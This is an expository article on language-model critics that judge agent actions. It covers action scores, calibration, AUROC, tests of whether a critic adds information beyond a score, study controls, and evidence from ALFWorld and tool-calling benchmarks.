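# Language-model critics as a second opinion on agent decisions: what they add to a numeric score

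## Agents, action scores and critics

A language-model agent pursues a task by taking a sequence of actions and reading the result of each. It can choose among several actions at most steps, and its developers can usually give each one a numeric score, which may be a probability, a confidence or an estimated value. A critic is a second language model, or a second call to the same one, that reads the situation and judges the agent's proposed action. Developers add critics hoping to catch mistakes that the score does not reveal.

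Take a task from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. The goal is to put a hot apple in the fridge. The agent has opened the fridge, found a tomato, a potato and a lettuce but no apple, and must decide where to look next. Cut down to four commands, with probabilities made up for illustration, the choice might look like this:

| Candidate action | Probability |
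|---|---|
| go to cabinet 1 | 0.47 |
| go to countertop 1 | 0.43 |
| go to drawer 1 | 0.06 |
| go to microwave 1 | 0.04 |

This example comes from an episode in Park, Im and Kwon (2026), *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*. The agent had just written that it might search the cabinets one by one. Its top two actions were almost tied, with log-probabilities that differed by 0.09, about the difference between probabilities of 0.47 and 0.43. A critic proposed the countertop instead, because apples more often lie on open surfaces. The agent went there, found two apples, heated one and finished the task.

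The critic's objection rested on a guess about where people keep apples. Searching the cabinets would have taken some extra steps and perhaps done no other harm, so calling that choice "wrong" is a judgement. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025) point out in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic* that tasks like this typically have no correct answer for each step. Researchers see only whether the whole task succeeded, so it is hard to grade a critic on each action.

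### The agent loop and where researchers test it

The apple episode uses the loop from *ReAct* (2022). The agent receives an observation in text, writes some reasoning and issues an action. The environment then carries out the action and returns the next observation. The candidate actions are those open to the agent at a given step. ALFWorld supplies them as a list of valid commands. In other settings they can't all be listed, such as when an agent can type any search query, so a score can rank only the options that someone has written down.

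An agent produces each action from its internal state, which includes the reasoning it has written, its memory of earlier steps, its scores, and the activations of its neural network. A critic can see all, some or none of these.

Three test environments recur in this literature. ALFWorld has six types of household task, some with a fixed order of steps (heat the mug, then put it on the table), and the agent receives a reward only for completing the goal. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the request. HotPotQA is a set of questions whose answers combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the agent can look up these articles while working on an answer.

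*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct-style agents succeed on ALFWorld because the worked examples in the prompt closely resemble the test tasks, not because the agents interleave reasoning with action. Adding a critic that comes with its own new examples could therefore raise success for reasons unrelated to the critic's judgement.

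### Three kinds of action score

The cheapest score is the log-probability of the action's text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of a whole command. Since a plain sum would penalise long commands, Park and colleagues take the average per token:

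$$\ell(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_j\mid x,r,a_{<j})$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th token of action $a$, $|a|$ is the number of tokens, $x$ is the context (task, observation and recent history) and $r$ is the reasoning the agent has just written. They then turn the averages into shares that sum to 1 over the candidate actions:

$$q(a)=\frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\ell(a')}}$$

The score depends on $r$, so an agent that has just written about searching cabinets will tend to give cabinet commands a high score, and the score partly repeats the reasoning. Averaging over tokens also shrinks the differences between commands. If both leading commands in the apple task were four tokens long, a gap of 0.09 per token would mean a gap of 0.36 for the full text, making one command about 1.4 times as likely as the other. The ratio of their shares $q$ would be only 1.09, so some of the near-tie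 comes from the formula.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the length problem in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* by giving each command a one-token label, such as A, B or C, and reading the labels' probabilities.

The researchers also collect stated confidence by prompting the model to write a probability for every option, with the probabilities summing to 1. This works even when a provider returns only text. Stated confidence can differ from the label probabilities. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, choosing by label probabilities completed 45.0% of one set of ALFWorld tasks, and choosing by written probabilities completed 49.3%. On another set, label probabilities did better, completing 58.2% of tasks against 38.8% for written probabilities. The phrase "the model's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the researchers measured it.

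A learned value takes the most resources of the three, because it requires past attempts to learn from. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) gathers these attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries many continuations of a task and passes their outcomes back to the earlier steps. This gives each step a Q-value, an estimate of how well the task will end if the agent takes that action. A separate model learns to predict these values and then guides the choice of action at each step. The model can also guide agents other than the one that produced the data, so an agent that is cheaper to run can collect data for a stronger one.

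A score is calibrated if it matches how often actions are right, so about 70% of actions scored 0.7 should be right. None of the three recipes guarantees calibration. The share $q$ measures how readily the model would write one command rather than another, so treating it as the chance that the command is right requires an extra assumption. Park and colleagues make that assumption explicitly when they set the agent's chance of error to 1 minus the share of its top action. In the table above, that would give "go to cabinet 1" a 53% chance of being wrong.

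The assumption can fail badly. Liu and colleagues collected 116 ALFWorld states in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV, a closed model built to return choices with probabilities, put 63.8% of its probability on setting the object down and 14.6% on the steps that had to come first. When the researchers removed placing the object from the goal and changed nothing else, the required steps received 77.6%. The model could evidently identify the right step, but the easier subgoal drew probability away from it. Unlike in the apple case, the wrong action led by a wide margin, so a check for near-ties would miss the error.

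### What a critic is and when it acts

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions the critic rates highly. The critic's output is a number, much like the learned value above. Researchers later used language models to judge text, at first mostly, as Liu and colleagues note, to compare finished responses rather than the steps of a long task. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) combines the two approaches by training a critic whose "value" is a passage of text. The passage predicts what will follow from an action and explains why the action is good or poor, and the actor uses it to revise the action.

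Critics in use today differ in what they return. The simplest output is a yes/no verdict, for instance on whether an action made a useful contribution to the goal. Even this can become a number. Dong and colleagues have a language model predict the next few steps, then compare the probabilities it gives to the words "GOOD" and "BAD":

$$Q=\log\frac{P(\text{GOOD})}{P(\text{BAD})}$$

If "GOOD" gets 0.8 and "BAD" 0.2, $Q$ is log 4, or about 1.4; at even odds it is 0.

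Other critics write a rating. The critic in *ProCeedRL* (2026) rates the agent's latest step from 0 to 10 and adds a written analysis, and the agent then redoes the step. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a critic to write about candidate actions using set criteria, including their contribution to the task and their efficiency. They argue that numbers rank candidate actions well enough but give an agent little guidance, while a written critique can explain what to change.

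A critic may also name an alternative action. In *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a cave with hidden pits and a monster. The critic gives what the paper calls a "second opinion", which consists of a rating between 0 and 1 and a better move if it has one. When the rating falls below 0.7, the critic's move replaces the agent's. This is an override, a term that also covers blocking an action, undoing it or sending it to a person. Naming an alternative is harder than objecting, because a critic that correctly rejects one of four candidate actions must still choose among the other three.

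A critic can act before an action runs or between whole attempts at a task. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) did both in ALFWorld. Its critic assigned a value to the current state during an episode, and after a failed episode it wrote feedback for the next try. In one example, the task called for a plate, and the feedback recorded that the critic gave a value of 1/3 when the agent picked up a pan. Reflexion (2023) is the best-known method built on written feedback between attempts.

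A critic that scores an action before it runs cannot take its consequences into account. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an agent put a mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. They asked JEV how much each action had helped. Given only the events up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the complete episode, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. A critic may therefore favour the same shortcut as the agent when it scores an action in advance. Liu and colleagues conclude that models of this type are better suited to scoring actions after an episode than to filtering them during it.

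### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a critic reviews 100 proposed actions, of which 20 are wrong. It objects to 14 of the wrong actions and 12 of the 80 right ones. The 6 wrong actions it lets through are misses, a rate of 30%. The 12 right actions it objects to are false alarms, a rate of 15%. Even at that rate, 12 of the critic's 26 objections, nearly half, are mistaken. An agent that changed its action after every objection would put 12 right actions at risk to correct at most 14 wrong ones, and fewer if some of the replacements were also wrong.

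Real judges can miss more than this one. Liu and colleagues tested six judges on 462 ALFWorld episodes containing actions that changed nothing, checking whether each judge gave those actions the lowest scores. In an episode with three such actions, they looked at the three lowest scores. The best judge missed 51.3% of the useless actions, even when it could see the whole episode.

A critic that objects more readily misses fewer wrong actions but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold for objecting. It is the chance that a signal ranks a random right action above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right actions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right action scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the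 AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC, so a score can rank actions well and still be misleading as a probability.

Park and colleagues checked an agent's own action probabilities in BabyAI-Text, a grid world with text commands. They compared the agent's top action at 178 decisions with the move of a built-in planning program, and sorted the decisions by an ambiguity score, which rises when the agent's probabilities spread over many actions or the top two nearly tie. Agent and planner disagreed on 17.8% of decisions in the least ambiguous quarter and 45.5% in the most ambiguous. These counts give an AUROC of roughly 0.64 for spotting a disagreement, if ties within a quarter count as half. A disagreement is not always an error, because the planner's move may not be the only right one, and ten episodes is a small sample. Still, the score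 seems to give some information about the agent's errors, though it misses many of them.

### The question for the second model

The agent already computes log-probabilities, so using them as a score takes almost no extra computation, whereas a critic needs further model calls. In Park and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, a plain ReAct agent used about 55,000 tokens per episode and completed 24.6% of tasks. Dong and colleagues' method, which calls its critic at every step, used 339,000 tokens and completed 61.2%.

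That is a large gain, but it does not isolate the effect of the critic's judgement, because the method also predicts future steps and writes short reflections. Dong and colleagues found that removing either one lowered success. They also found that the agent's probabilities and the critic's values put the same action first in 49.8% of decisions. In the rest they differed, and the combined rule followed the agent in 29.1% of all decisions, the critic in 19.3% and neither in 1.8%. A critic must sometimes differ from the score to add anything, but these figures don't show how often the critic was right when they differed. Measuring what the critic adds requires testing whether its output improves predictions of which actions are right beyond what the score achieves alone.

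## How to test whether a critic adds anything to a score

Let Y stand for whether a proposed action is right, S for its action score and C for the critic's output. The critic adds information if C still helps to predict Y for someone who already has S. Information theory writes this condition as

$$I(Y;C\mid S)=H(Y\mid S)-H(Y\mid S,C)>0$$

$H(Y\mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about whether an action is right once we know its score. $H(Y\mid S,C)$ is the average uncertainty once we also know the critic's output. The difference, $I(Y;C\mid S)$, is how much the critic's output reduces the uncertainty left by the score. It is zero when, among actions with the same score, the critic gives right and wrong actions the same mix of verdicts.

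*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) used this condition to test whether doctors add anything to a medical risk score. The condition doesn't require the second opinion to come from a person, so it applies equally well to a critic.

### Why a second reading of the same text can help

A critic often reads the same text as the agent and may even be the same model, with the same weights, but its verdict can still add information to the score. The score is a single number computed from that text, and the verdict can keep information that the score loses. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data can't increase the information the data carry about anything else. The theorem implies that the verdict can't carry more information than the whole text, but the verdict can still carry information that the score doesn't.

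The theorem also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In principle the message carries all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting it creates information that this reader can use. The paper therefore defines information relative to the prediction methods available to an observer, and under that definition computation can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also argues that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

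A critic also assesses something a log-probability doesn't measure, such as whether the command will help finish the task. In the apple example, the critic took into account where people keep apples. The agent may never have done this, even if it had the same knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that a model's judgement of its own answer differs from its log-probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, but the remaining variation could still be noise. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.75 for the average log-probability, and neither figure shows how well the two would do together. *Evaluation Pitfalls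 and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) is more directly relevant because it reports that the probabilities behind the digits of a stated confidence carry useful signal beyond the usual token log-probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that, when asked for a rating, Gemma mostly retrieved an assessment it had already formed rather than computing a new one. They altered and blocked activations at chosen points in the text, and showed that the assessment had largely formed by the line break after the answer, before the model reached the request for a rating. Their main experiments did not let the model reason in writing before giving its rating, so a critic that writes out an analysis may do more new computation.

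### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 800 right and 200 wrong. Its score is high for 800 of them (720 right, 80 wrong) and low for the other 200 (80 right, 120 wrong). Flagging every low-score decision as an error correctly classifies the 720 right decisions with high scores and the 120 wrong ones with low scores, for a total of 840, or 84%.

A critic that rejects exactly the low-score actions is also 84% accurate, but it adds no information beyond the score. The score already determines every verdict, so $I(Y;C\mid S)$ is zero.

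A different critic is only 75% accurate, but its errors are independent of the score. It approves 75% of right actions and rejects 75% of wrong ones, whether the score is high or low. Combining its verdicts with the score gives four groups:

| Score | Critic | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | approves | 540 | 20 | 96% |
| High | rejects | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| Low | approves | 60 | 30 | 67% |
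| Low | rejects | 20 | 90 | 18% |

The best rule at a 50% threshold flags an action only if it is more likely wrong than right. In the low band, the critic's approval raises the chance that an action is right from 40% to 67%, so the rule no longer flags the 90 actions the critic approves. This avoids 60 false alarms but misses 30 wrong actions that the score alone would have flagged, so the rule classifies 30 more actions correctly overall. With the score and critic combined, it classifies 870 actions correctly, or 87%, even though the critic alone is less accurate than the score alone.

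In the high band, the critic's objections do not change the decision, because an objection lowers the chance that an action is right from 90% to 75%, which is still above 50%. Following these objections would catch 60 errors but raise 180 false alarms. An independent critic would have to be more than 90% accurate for its objection to lower the chance that an action is right below 50%. In the low band, an accuracy above 60% is enough for its approval to raise that chance above 50%.

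The critic's objections in the high band are informative even though they don't change any decisions there. The score alone leaves an uncertainty of 0.395 nats, and adding the critic reduces this to 0.331. About 61% of that reduction comes from the high band. The objections could change decisions under a different threshold. For instance, if missing an error were more than three times as bad as a false alarm, it would be worth flagging the actions with a 75% chance of being right.

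This reasoning depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent, which may be far from true of real models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined JEV's most confident errors when it graded texts on scales with ordered levels. In these cases, 96.0% of other language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

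### Three claims and their tests

Papers on critics tend to conflate three claims that need separate tests: that the critic predicts errors, that it helps predict errors even when the score is known, and that using it improves outcomes.

A critic's own AUROC shows whether it predicts errors, but not whether it adds anything to the score. In the worked example, the score, the echo and the independent critic all have an AUROC of 0.75. For a yes/no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of right actions approved and the share of wrong actions rejected, which is (90% + 60%)/2 for the echo and (75% + 75%)/2 for the independent critic. Ranking the decisions by the four groups in the table gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

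Critics with equal AUROCs can also differ in how many errors they help a reviewer find. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proves that AUROC depends only on how common errors are and on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible amount of review. If a person has time to review 200 of the 1,000 decisions, reviewing the echo's 200 rejections finds 120 errors. The independent critic rejects 350 actions, and a random 200 of those contain about 86 errors. With time for 350 reviews, the person finds 150 errors using the independent critic and about 135 using the echo. Gulati and Wunder saw a similar effect when Qwen2.5 7B judged its own answers to school maths problems. They compared the judge's probability of "yes, correct" with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The AUROCs were too close to separate, but with 5% of answers reviewed, the probe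 caught 40.2% of errors and the judge 30.8%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) likewise found that the choice of measure can change which confidence signal looks better, even on identical answers.

To test whether a critic helps predict errors beyond what the score predicts, researchers can fit two models on decisions with known outcomes, one predicting Y from S alone and the other from both S and C. They then compare the models' predictions on held-out decisions. A standard measure is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what happened. In the worked example, with enough data, adding C would lower cross-entropy from 0.395 to 0.331, the same values as the uncertainties given above.

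Real gains can be much smaller. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) made this kind of comparison when predicting how well four language models answered 6,550 questions about long texts. Adding three properties of each question to a fitted model that already used the task, the language model and the text length lowered cross-entropy from 0.3951 to 0.3928, or 0.6%. The comparison kept all the scores for a question on the same side of each train-test split. An agent study should do the same with all the steps of a task. Otherwise, the fitted model can learn which tasks are hard and appear to have learned which actions are wrong.

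The model without the critic also has to capture how the chance of being right varies with the score. If that chance rises steeply only at the top of the scale, a straight-line fit will miss the curve, and even a critic that only echoes the score could appear to help by supplying it. The result also depends on what S includes. A critic may improve predictions when S is only the top action's probability, yet add nothing once S also includes the gap to the second action.

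Alur and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no fitted model. They pair cases with the same inputs, swap the two expert judgements within randomly chosen pairs, and check whether the judgements then match the outcomes less well. If the experts have nothing to add, swapping should make no systematic difference. They applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors admitted 86% of them, and their decisions matched the later outcomes in 55% of cases. A cutoff on a standard risk score matched them in 79%. But in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to that score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2. So although the doctors were less accurate than the score, they were using information that it did not contain.

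For a critic, each pair would be two actions with the same score, such as one right and one wrong action from the same band of the worked example. When the independent critic approves only one of them, it approves the right one nine times out of ten. The echo always gives both the same verdict.

Either test works best if you record the critic's verdicts but hide them from the agent. Alur and colleagues note that their method does not cover judgements that affect the outcome they predict. If an objection makes the agent change course, the final result no longer shows whether the original action was right.

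Testing whether a critic improves outcomes requires letting it intervene. The simplest design is a matched run, in which the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the critic's overrides. The net gain is the number of tasks that succeed only with the critic minus the number that succeed only without it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 across three agents. On 100 HotPotQA questions, one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, answered 64.0% correctly without the critic and at most 38.5% with it, although the critic's AUROC for that agent alone was 0.90. A critic can therefore predict failure well and still make outcomes worse. The paper did not compare the critic with an action score, so it leaves open whether the critic adds information to one.

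A matched run also needs to be repeated, because scores vary between runs even without a critic. GLM-4.7, another of their agents, scored between 66% and 74% on the same questions in three runs without one. Some apparent rescues and losses will therefore be due to chance, and comparing two runs without the critic shows roughly how many to expect.

Alur and colleagues treat added information as necessary for a person and an algorithm to do better together, but leave open how to use it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts their test to college advising, to test whether advisers' actions predict students' later outcomes beyond what administrative data predict. Passing this test is necessary for advisers' help to be well targeted, but does not show that the help worked. A better outcome also does not prove that a critic added information, because interrupting an agent or giving it more computation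 can change its results regardless of the critic's verdict.

### Controls for a fair study

The most important control replaces the critic with the score alone. If the critic can send 10% of actions back for another try, the control should send back the 10% with the lowest scores. Gulati and Wunder's experiment on extra computation shows why this comparison matters. They had models answer maths problems once, then chose 10% of the problems for five new attempts and a majority vote. With Gemma 3 12B, choosing the problems with the probe gave an accuracy 0.89 points higher than choosing at random, but the judge's own probability, which was already available, gave the same improvement. With Llama 3.1 8B, whose judge was weaker, the probe beat the judge by 1.22 points.

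The same experiment also controls for computation. Giving Llama five new attempts on every problem raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, so giving them to a random 10% of problems would raise it by about 0.7 points. Choosing the 10% with the probe added another 2.2 points, and only this part of the gain reflects better selection. The control is incomplete because it counts attempts but not the computation used to run the judge.

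Agent studies badly need a control that retries the plain agent with the same token budget as the critic method. Dong and colleagues' critic method used about six times as many tokens as the plain ReAct agent, which completed 24.6% of its ALFWorld tasks. If six attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed 82% of the time, which is more often than the critic method succeeded. The real figure would be lower because some tasks are hard on every attempt, but retries would still be a much tougher comparison than a single attempt.

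Replacing the critic's output with a random number tests whether the output's content matters. In a fitted model, repeating this many times shows how much improvement can arise by chance. In a live run, any number may prompt the agent to check its work. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found in *Proxy Confidence* that a random number helped as much as the critic's on one of two benchmarks. They also attached the critic's real numbers to the wrong actions. This removes only the link between each number and its action, and keeps the mix of high and low values, which random numbers may not.

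When the critic interrupts the agent, another control should interrupt equally often but at random times. Comparing the two shows whether the critic's timing is better than chance. Vasudev and colleagues found only a small difference between their critic and a policy that intervened at the same rate, and both did worse than leaving the agent alone.

Finally, the labels for Y should not come from a language model. On all seven sets of graded texts in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the models agreed with one another more than with human raters. On one set of student essays, average agreement was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and people (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A critic graded by another model could therefore score well by sharing that model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using only benchmarks where running the code or matching a known answer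 shows whether an action is correct.

The final result of a task can also serve as a label without a language model, but it gives little information about individual steps. Vasudev and colleagues labelled every step of an attempt with the outcome of the whole attempt, so a sensible step in a failed attempt counted as a failure. Their test set also came from only 21 tasks. A critic can reach a high AUROC on such labels partly by recognising hard tasks, without identifying the action that went wrong.

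## What to read from the critic: probabilities, ratings or verdicts

A developer who asks a critic whether an action is correct can use the reply in several ways. The critic can write yes or no, or it can write a rating such as 80 out of 100. If the critic's token probabilities are available, the developer can ignore the written reply and look at how likely "yes" was. Gulati and Wunder scored their judge this way:

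$$P(\text{YES})=\frac{q(\text{YES})}{q(\text{YES})+q(\text{NO})}$$

Here $q(\text{YES})$ and $q(\text{NO})$ are the total probabilities the judge gives to tokens meaning yes and to tokens meaning no at the point where it must give its verdict.

A plain yes or no discards most of this information. Suppose a critic gives three right actions a $P(\text{YES})$ of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones 0.55 and 0.20. Every right action ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. If the critic writes only "yes" or "no", with "yes" for any probability above 0.5, the wrong action at 0.55 gets the same verdict as the three right ones. With ties counted as half, the AUROC falls to 0.75, although the probabilities haven't changed.

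### A second model that scores tool calls

Zhao and colleagues at Amazon designed their critic for agents that run on commercial models. The providers of these models usually hide token probabilities, so a developer can't compute the agent's log-probability. The researchers instead gave a smaller open-weight model the agent's input and proposed tool call, then computed scores from the smaller model's probabilities. Their main critic was Qwen3-32B, used without further training. The agents were five models from three families.

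They tested four scores. To see how these differ, suppose a customer asks for a 20-euro refund on order 1047. The agent proposes a call to a refund tool with the right order number and amount, but the currency set to USD.

The simplest score is $P(\text{YES})$ in reply to the question "is this correct?", which judges the call as a whole.

The value likelihood measures how readily the critic would have filled in the same arguments as the agent. A program feeds the agent's exact call to the critic and records the probability the critic gives each token (teacher forcing). It then averages the log-probabilities per token, as with the agent's own log-probability score, but only over the argument values, here the order number, the amount and the currency. It leaves out brackets, field names and other fixed text because these can outnumber the value tokens. In *Confidence scores for gated automation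 of large language models* (2026), four-fifths of the generated tokens were formatting or a longer explanatory answer, so the main likelihood score covered only the short answer.

A value can also be likely just because it is common. The request-adjusted likelihood corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability the critic gives the same value without the customer's request. In a made-up example, the critic gives USD a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.60 without it, and EUR 0.25 with the request and 0.05 without it. The plain likelihood is higher for USD, the wrong value. After the subtraction, USD scores log(0.30/0.60), about −0.7, and EUR scores log(0.25/0.05), about 1.6.

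Finally, the tool preference shows whether the critic would have chosen the agent's tool over four similar ones, such as one that cancels the order.

These scores are quick to compute because the critic generates at most one token. On a single GPU, the smaller Qwen3-14B took a median of 123 milliseconds to compute $P(\text{YES})$ and 159 milliseconds to compute the value likelihood. The likelihood scores require a model that gives probabilities for text it didn't generate. $P(\text{YES})$ requires only the probabilities of the critic's own output, which some commercial services provide.

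### Probabilities against written ratings

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of reading Qwen3-32B's judgment of the same actions, a written rating from 0 to 100 and $P(\text{YES})$. Using the probability instead of the rating raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets, and by 0.02 on the sixth. The model and the content of the prompt were the same, so the written rating must have lost information that the probability kept. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) similarly found that scores computed from token probabilities ranked scientific hypotheses better than a prompted judge did.

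Across five datasets with 2,439 items, the critic's $P(\text{YES})$ beat the agent's own stated confidence by only 0.022 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.043. Since reading the probability had added at least 0.09 on most datasets, a written rating from this critic would probably have ranked the actions worse than the agent's stated confidence did. Most of the smaller model's advantage over the agent came from having probabilities that the researchers could read.

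The gap was widest on hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, where the critic's $P(\text{YES})$ reached an AUROC of 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence reached 0.598. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judging code is easier than writing it, and that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect this. However, the critic was a large open model and the test covered only 139 solutions, so the result doesn't show that a small critic could do as well. The advantage also depends on the agent. On a standard set of tool-calling tasks, $P(\text{YES})$ only matched stated confidence for the three agents outside the closed commercial family.

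Another way to get a number from a closed model is to sample it several times and measure how often its answers agree. This worked poorly for the two commercial agents, because 94–96% of their repeated calls were identical. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62 for these agents, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the critic's likelihood scores. For two open models whose answers varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the critic did not clearly beat it.

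A rating the critic writes is sometimes a better guide than a probability read from the model. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as critics on four sets of web, phone and shell tasks. One method asked the critic whether an action was correct and read the probability of the word "TRUE". Another let the critic reason in writing and then write a number. The written number had the higher AUROC in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task set, the probability had the higher AUROC in three, and they tied in one. With Qwen3-Next as the critic, the AUROC of the probability was below 0.5 on all four task sets, which is worse than guessing.

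These results don't directly contradict those from Amazon, because Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt content fixed and their critic gave its verdict in a single token. Reasoning first may improve the critic's judgement enough to outweigh the information lost in writing a number. A fairer comparison would let the critic reason first for both the probability and the rating.

Reading a probability from the first token can also mislead in practice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that compare two responses. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers still read a verdict from the first token, it usually favored the response shown first. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 89.7% of these verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. Overall accuracy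 changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

Zhao and colleagues found that such details can determine a result. On xLAM, a dataset of single tool calls, $P(\text{YES})$ had an AUROC of 0.720 when they read it from the critic's freely generated token. The AUROC was close to chance when they forced a choice between YES and NO.

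### What stated confidence predicts

The confidence rating a model writes can help predict what the model will do even when it is a poor guide to whether the model is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option trivia questions. They recorded the probability of each chosen answer and separately asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain.

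Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the answer probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four language models, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probability, the difficulty of the question and several other properties. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised the fitted model's pseudo-R², which measures how well it explains a yes/no outcome, from 0.153 to 0.215. Adding the answer probability to a fitted model that already included stated confidence also improved the prediction.

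This kind of comparison can show whether a critic adds to a score, but the outcome here is whether the model answers, not whether its answer is right. The researchers also changed how often Gemma 3 27B answered by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to its activations. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%. A developer could therefore use a model's stated confidence to predict when it will abstain, but its answer probabilities would better predict its mistakes.

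### Which score catches which error

The best score in the Amazon study depended on where an action could go wrong. AppWorld simulates apps that the agent operates by writing Python. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether agents call tools correctly, and NESTFUL requires calls that use the results of earlier calls. The AUROCs below are for one of the commercial agents with Qwen3-32B as the critic. The "combined" column shows results from averaging the rankings from $P(\text{YES})$ and the value likelihood.

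| Tasks | Where errors tend to be | P(YES) | Value likelihood | Combined | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | whole action | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic | whole action | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | argument values | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| NESTFUL | argument values | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | argument values | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.62 | 0.528 |
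| BFCL, missing function | choice of tool | 0.592 | – | – | 0.624 |

$P(\text{YES})$ did best when the whole action was wrong, but it was close to chance when the agent lacked a required argument, where a call can look sensible and still contain an invented value. The value likelihood detected more of these errors. On the missing-function tasks, the tool preference reached 0.681, well above $P(\text{YES})$.

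A separate check on NESTFUL supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues computed the share of correct argument values in each call by exact matching, without a language model. The value likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.41 with this share when they counted only literal values, while $P(\text{YES})$ had one of 0.02. The verdict evidently carried almost no information about individual arguments.

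The two scores combine well because they mostly catch different errors. The rank correlation between them was at most 0.36, and averaging their rankings beat either score alone on all three of the table's datasets where argument values were the main risk. On the missing-parameter tasks, a trained combination did better still, reaching 0.697 on the 565 calls that had arguments. But averaging can also make a good score worse by mixing in a poor one, as it did on the basic BFCL tasks. Averaging mainly helps to avoid very bad results when a developer doesn't know what kind of error to expect. Over six datasets, averaging was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while $P(\text{YES})$ alone fell short by up to 0.180 and the value likelihood by up to 0.165.

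The scores also differ in how much they depend on the critic's size. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B changed the AUROC of the value likelihood by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. For $P(\text{YES})$, the larger model was significantly better in six of nine comparisons. This suggests that a small model can estimate whether a value is plausible, but that deciding whether a call is correct takes a more capable one. The evidence for a general rule is weak because the comparisons cover only two sizes from one model family.

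A critic can also give the wrong action a higher likelihood than the right one. In the refund example, it gave USD, the wrong currency, a higher likelihood than EUR because dollars are common. Zhao and colleagues saw this on some datasets, where a generic or default value scored higher than the unusual one the request called for. They used labelled examples to decide, for each kind of task, whether a high likelihood should count for or against an action. Without that step, a developer could block correct actions and approve wrong ones.

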